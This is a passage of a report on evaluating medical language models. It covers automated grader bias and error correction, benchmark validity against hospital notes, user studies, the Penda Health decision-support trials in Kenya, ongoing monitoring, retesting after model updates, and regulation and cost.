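Developers can use the same criteria to improve a model. Zhang and colleagues either put the criteria in the prompt as a handbook, or showed a model the criteria its answer had failed and asked it to revise. Scores on 362 hard HealthBench questions rose by between 19% and 66% of their original values. HealthBench was a sensible test, because a model that has seen RubricsTree's criteria would have an unfair advantage on RubricsTree itself. But much of the gain was in completeness, so blinded clinicians should check whether the revised answers are better or only longer.

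### How often do people check the graders?

The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues covers 49 healthcare studies that used automated graders. Thirteen (27%) involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested the grader for bias of any kind. One checked whether it favoured longer answers, two checked whether it favoured its own answers, and none checked whether its marks stayed stable over time.

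A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 134 studies. In 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, the grader gave the same mark as the experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was usually higher for well-defined tasks, such as checking facts against a record, than for judging advice on mental health.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are good. If 98% of the diabetes assistant's answers are acceptable, a grader that passes every answer will agree with clinicians 98% of the time but never find a failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

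kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so a grader that passes every answer has a kappa of zero. In one study in the larger review, agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59. Agreement also depends on which experts the grader is compared with. One grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

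The larger review also describes several ways graders fail. They may favour longer answers, the first answer in a pair, or fluent writing that contains factual errors. They sometimes invent faults, and they can misunderstand clinical details. In the Taiwanese study of diagnosis coding, for example, automated graders confused long-standing conditions with new ones, which made the coding model look better than it was.

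Some of these biases are easy to test for. Testers can swap the order of two answers, or add a true but irrelevant paragraph to an answer and see whether its score rises. The MedJUDGE review suggests keeping the correlation between score and length below 0.2 among answers of similar quality, but describes this limit as a starting point that still needs testing on clinical tasks.

A grader's bias towards related models is harder to detect. Models from the same developer often learn from similar data, so a grader may miss errors that a related model tends to make. Both reviews warn about this, and in the larger one, 67% of the studies used OpenAI's models as graders. To reduce the risk, a hospital can use a grader from another developer, or several graders from different developers. Zhang and colleagues showed that RubricsTree's scores were stable across four graders, but all four were versions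 of Gemini.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate grader can greatly exaggerate a low failure rate. Suppose 2% of the diabetes assistant's answers are unacceptable, and the grader is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it fails 18 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 good ones. It therefore reports a failure rate of 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. (All figures about the assistant in this part are illustrative.)

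If p is the true failure rate, a is the share of bad answers that the grader fails, and b is the share of good answers that it passes, then

reported rate = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Testers who know a and b can work backwards:

p = (reported rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8, or 2%.

Grader error also makes differences between models look smaller. If another assistant fails 4% of the time, the same grader would report a failure rate of 13.2%. One assistant makes twice as many errors as the other, but their reported rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

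The correction works only if a and b are right for the answers under test, and they can change from one setting to another. Suppose the assistant moves to a new clinic, where its true failure rate is still 2% but the grader passes only 88% of good answers. The grader reports a failure rate of 13.6%. If testers still assume it passes 90% of good answers, they calculate a failure rate of 4.5% and conclude that the assistant has become much worse. If the grader instead passes 92% of good answers, the same calculation gives a failure rate below zero.

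Many things could cause such a change, including another language, unfamiliar drug names, longer records, a new guideline, or criteria written for another country, as in the Japanese version of HealthBench.

A grader's error rates can also differ between models in the same clinic. Suppose a grader fails 90% of the bad answers from a rival's model but only 70% of those from a model related to the grader, and wrongly fails 10% of good answers from both. If each model's true failure rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 18% for the rival's model and 16% for the related one. Using the same correction for both would not remove this false difference.

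Clinicians therefore need to mark a sample of answers in each new setting, and for each model in a comparison. They should include answers that the grader passed, because checking only the failures cannot reveal what it missed. The true failure rate is then

share failed by the grader × share of those that are bad + share passed × share of those that are bad

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and the clinicians mark a random 300 of those it failed and a random 300 of those it passed. With the error rates in the first example, this would measure the 2% failure rate to within roughly 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 points if the clinicians marked 600 answers chosen at random without using the grader. The 0.7-point margin is only approximate, because a sample of 300 passed answers will often contain no bad ones. In that case, by the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed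 answers could still be bad.

These calculations treat the clinicians' marks as correct, but clinicians often disagree. Two clinicians could mark each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the hospital should report how often the two disagreed. At three minutes per answer, they would need 60 hours in total to mark the 600 answers, plus time for the third. Marking all 10,000 this way would take the two 1,000 hours in total.

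## Do test results predict what happens in real care?

Clinicians can mark every answer correctly and still be using the wrong test. Suppose the diabetes assistant scores 90% on three runs of a test in which every record contains a recent kidney result. The test is reliable, because it gives the same score each time. But if a third of the clinic's real records lack that result, the score reveals little about how the assistant will do there. The test then has poor validity, which is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. (All figures about the assistant in this section are illustrative.)

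### Examination knowledge and clinical work

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style questions, but 45% to 69% on the practice tests and 40% to 50% on safety assessments.

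The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the two kinds of test use different cases and scales. One of the practice results, for example, is a HealthBench score of 60, which is the share of rubric points earned, not the share of patients who got the right advice. The review also covers only work up to August 2025, and general models have since scored higher on a sample of HealthBench. Comparing test formats is more informative. In one study that Gong and colleagues cite, models correctly diagnosed 82% of written cases, but 62.7% when they had to get the facts through a conversation.

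In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a benchmark before they use it to test models. They borrow the method from psychology. A depression questionnaire is valid if its scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses, its questions cover the full range of symptoms, and differences in score reflect differences in depression. A medical benchmark should likewise predict accuracy on real patients, cover the work clinicians do, and rank models by the skill it is meant to measure.

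To show that such checks are feasible, they matched each MedQA question to ten notes from a large US hospital in which the doctor reached the same diagnosis or chose the same drug. The table shows four of the seven models. Its last column counts only the patients whose matching MedQA question the model answered correctly.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Hospital notes, after a correct MedQA answer |
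|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |

Llama 3 had the lowest MedQA score of the four models but did best on the hospital notes. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published figures, is about zero. A correct examination answer also only weakly predicted a correct answer for a matching patient, since accuracy on those patients was only 1 to 14 percentage points higher than on all patients.

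Accuracy fell partly because the notes came without answer options, and GPT-4 often gave no answer. Two patients who end up with the same drug may also have little else in common. The seven models are old, and too few to establish that MedQA rankings are useless. But the experiment shows that a hospital can check a benchmark against its own notes. Alaa and colleagues also found that MedQA favours diagnosis over treatment, which makes it a poor guide to an assistant meant to propose the next treatment.

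A test can also underestimate how well a model would perform in real care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that when ChatGPT Health under-triaged many emergencies in an earlier test, some of the failures depended on how the test presented the case. The researchers reran two of the failed cases, on asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, without the exam-style wording. The same check would be useful for any alarming result, because patients do not write in the format of a test.

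### From old records to a randomised trial

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* describes evidence as a series of steps that starts with tests on past data, moves to silent running on new patients, and ends with a randomised comparison with routine care. Supervised use, in which clinicians see the model's answers but make every decision, fits between the last two. Each step gives different information about robustness, adaptability and scalability.

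| Step | Robustness | Adaptability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Loss under chosen changes, such as new wording or another hospital | Gain from local examples on fixed cases | Speed and cost in an artificial load test |
| Silent running | Quality on today's records, with late and missing results | Whether the local set-up works with the live record system | Waiting times in the real busy hours |
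| Supervised use | Whether clinicians notice the errors that remain | How much training and redesign staff need | Time spent checking, and alerts that staff ignore |
| Randomised comparison | Whether any benefit holds across clinics and patients | Whether the benefit appears with ordinary local support | Effect on patients and cost per patient |

Past data remain useful for rare dangers because testers can collect 200 old cases of ketoacidosis, while a two-week silent run may not include one. But only the later steps include people, and most research stops before them. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) used software to sort 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 of those were randomised trials.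 The exact counts are uncertain because the software may have missorted some records, but such errors are unlikely to change the finding that few used these designs.

### A good model with a real user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether a model's knowledge reaches the person using it. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such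 as the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models directly. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant asked the questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
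| Alone: chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model did much worse than the models themselves. Fewer than 34.5% of them named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Participants left out facts, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when tested alone. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the facts, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. When a model did mention a relevant condition, participants left it out of their answer about half the time. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,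 only 34% of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The wording of messages also affected the advice. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Examination questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures. The models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results in each scenario had no relationship with those of real people, and only a weak one for the level of care. This is a reason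 for caution about tests with simulated patients, such as AIPatient Arena.

The gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because every answer was one of five options. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56%, about 12 points above their users' best result. The participants were also not ill, and somebody with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or less fully out of fear. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher benchmark score can't show whether they do, so the study needs repeating with current models.

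*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that most tests of language models start with a clear case, which doctors in practice have to build from a patient's vague first account by taking a history. It cites an old outpatient study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A test of the diabetes assistant that begins with "58-year-old man, newly diagnosed, normal kidney function" leaves out the history-taking that a nurse would otherwise do.

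### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians might use a model better than the public does. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this more thoroughly than most. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge.

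Penda first had officers use the tool under supervision and later also ran it silently. Officers were already using an early version with patients when Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. But officers had to click a button to get advice and used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. In the next study, half the officers in each clinic received the new version. For the others, it ran silently, which showed what warnings they would have seen.

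*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to officers who had the tool with 18,990 visits to officers who did not, at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table gives the results after the first month.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
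|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22–41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

These reductions imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

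The study found problems that no benchmark would have shown. When many officers used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful, and Penda discovered this only by watching officers at work. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds. In the first month, officers also ignored many red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed each officer how often they left a red warning unresolved. Engineers were improving the tool in the same period, so coaching may not explain all of the later gain.

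The main weakness is that the doctors judged care only from the notes. A tool that prompts officers to write more can therefore improve the rating without improving the care. This is most likely in history-taking, which had the largest gain. Pairs of doctors agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, employed several of the researchers and selected the raters.

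### The randomised trial

A stricter test of patient outcomes followed within days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each event without knowing which group the patient was in. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, though two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

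Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

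The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of failure would take roughly 40,000 patients, under their assumptions about how patients cluster by officer.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again found better notes, with 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Both results can be true, because doctors in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of these errors must have little effect within 14 days, since many infections clear up anyway and an unnecessary antibiotic seldom causes a return visit.

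The experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as safe and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts thought the officer's decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier review of the same tool, reports that the tool led to the removal of all risk in an officer's first notes in 8% of visits. It also found that officers took up harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates. A model's advice can be good on average but have little effect, or a bad one, depending on which suggestions people accept.

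Another limit is that few patients at risk of type 2 diabetes were tested. Officers with the tool classed 50% of eligible patients as at risk, compared with 54% for officers without it, but only 5% to 6% of the at-risk patients in each group had a diabetes test. Identifying risk better cannot help many people if about 19 in 20 at-risk patients go untested, whatever the reason. Before buying the diabetes assistant, a clinic should check whether patients can get the tests and medicines it will recommend.

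The network is private and urban and already audits its care closely, so clinics with lower standards might gain more. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned, which would make the groups more alike. The follow-up was too short to show effects on chronic disease, and the trial was too small to detect rare harms, although reviewers linked none of the 33 serious events to the tool.

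In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested model feedback on care plans in two Nigerian clinics. A health worker wrote a plan for each patient, received the model's feedback and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient and assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions, so the evaluation did not rely on notes alone. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. These changes show that the feedback influenced prescribing, but the examination and laboratory results are needed to judge whether they were improvements. The design needs fewer patients than a trial with separate groups, but each patient receives only one course of treatment, so it cannot compare how patients fare under the two plans.

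### Approval tests expire

Even a good trial tests one version of a model in one setting. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study's title or abstract to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Among randomised trials, the median was 21 months, and 62% tested a model family its developer no longer updates. Half did not identify the version precisely enough to establish which one was tested.

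They conclude that the delay comes from researchers' choice of models rather than the length of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. This is open to doubt, since only 22 trials fell into that group, and a trial can begin with a current model and finish after its developer has dropped it. They also suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced, with rules fixed in advance for when and how to do it, which is sound either way.

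Prompts, guidelines and patients also change, and hospitals cannot rely on users to report the effects. After ratings fell at the Brussels hospital, Griot and colleagues recommended automated monitoring. A supplier may also change the model without the hospital knowing. If the hospital ran the same 100 questions every night, a sudden shift in the answers would give early warning that something had changed.

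### Monitoring an ability across several tasks

Hospitals often use one model for many jobs, and checking each job separately can miss a fault they share. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose grouping tasks by the ability they depend on, such as summarising, extracting facts or translating. A hospital could apply the idea as follows:

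1. List every use of each model, including prompts that staff have written for themselves.
2. Group the uses by ability, and choose measures and alarm limits for each group.
3. Let automated graders screen many outputs, and have clinicians review the ones they flag and a random sample of the rest.
4. Combine the error counts within each group, while still watching each task.
5. Name somebody who has to find the cause of an alarm and correct it.
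6. Try to fix the prompt, the document search or the staff training before replacing the model, then check related models for the same fault.

Suppose a hospital uses one model to write discharge summaries, clinic notes and patient instructions, and checks 1,000 of each every month. Normally about ten of each omit an important fact. One month the counts are 14, 15 and 16. Any one of these could easily be chance, since even a count of 16 or more would occur by chance about one month in 20. But the total is 45 instead of the usual 30, and a total that high would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100. In a similar example from Kellogg and colleagues, the combined errors come from records above a certain length, and shortening the input solves the problem for all three tasks.

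Combining tasks can also hide a fault. If omissions doubled in patient instructions and fell slightly elsewhere, the total might look normal. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. The diabetes assistant's treatment advice is one such use. They propose the method but report no trial showing that it catches more errors or catches them sooner. They also have not settled how often to test or where to set the limits.

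### A retest plan for the diabetes assistant

Suppose the developer of the assistant's underlying model releases a new version. The clinic could handle the update like this:

1. **Fix both versions.** The old version stays in use. The team records the new model's exact version, prompt, settings and guideline documents, and changes nothing during the test.
2. **Rerun the robustness specification.** Both versions answer the same 1,000 cases five times, and the new one has to meet every limit that applied at launch.
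3. **Read the new mistakes.** If the score rises from 90% to 91%, the new version may have corrected 40 cases and broken 30. Clinicians read all 30, because one of them may be a dangerous error that the old version never made.
4. **Check the grader again.** Clinicians mark 300 answers that the automated grader passed and 300 that it failed, since its error rates may differ for the new model.
5. **Run silently for two weeks.** The team compares how the two versions handle missing results, and measures waiting times on the busiest mornings.
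6. **Test it with people.** Fifty patients and ten nurses use it on prepared cases. This is too few to measure accuracy closely, but enough to reveal common misunderstandings.
7. **Start with one clinic.** Clinicians confirm every recommendation for a month, and the team can return to the old version within an hour.

A new prompt needs at least the first three steps. A revised guideline also needs them, plus new cases for the advice that has changed. A move to another clinic needs external validation on that clinic's patients, even if the model is the same.

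### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. An assistant that proposes treatment would normally be high-risk. Article 15 requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, but the Act sets no pass mark. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under Article 43, a substantial change requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to monitor it and report risks. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. The European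 Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year, so a hospital would need to check which date applies.

In the United States, the rules depend first on whether the software is a medical device. Federal law exempts some tools that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the reasons for the advice. The exemption does not cover tools that advise patients. For devices, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Steps 1 to 5 above would supply much of the protocol. A manufacturer would find it harder to plan for an update if an outside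 developer had not yet disclosed its content.

US manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but these reports would rarely reveal a slow decline in the quality of advice. Many language models may face no device review. An analysis cited by Gong and colleagues found that none of 1,016 AI devices authorised by the FDA by 2024 used a large language model, and Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Without device review, retesting depends on the hospital and its contract with the supplier.

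### Who can afford to keep testing?

Suppose the model changes four times a year, and each retest takes 100 hours of staff time at £60 an hour. Retesting then costs £24,000 a year. That is 48 pence per question for a hospital that asks the assistant 50,000 questions a year, but £12 per question for a small clinic that asks 2,000. The clinic's cost could easily exceed the value of the advice.

Much of the work is the same at every clinic, so fifty clinics could share the tests of rewording, emergencies and superseded advice. If these tests take 75 of the 100 hours, each clinic's share is an hour and a half, plus 25 hours for its own tests. This would lower the small clinic's cost to about £3.20 per question.

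Clinics can share tests without sharing patients' records. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own data and publish only the validation scores, so that others can see which benchmarks predict performance in hospitals like theirs. Kellogg and colleagues propose pooling monitoring data in a similar way, with hospitals recording how they use their models in a standard format. Both schemes need an organisation to run them. Suppliers should not control it, and it would have to keep some cases private so that developers cannot train on them.

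A shared service could not do the 25 hours of local testing. Penda's slow responses and the missing pathology results in Brussels came from the connection between a model and one organisation's systems, so a central laboratory would not have found either problem. A clinic that cannot spare the time could keep the old version until a neighbouring clinic with the same record software has tested the new one, but only if the developer still offers the old version.
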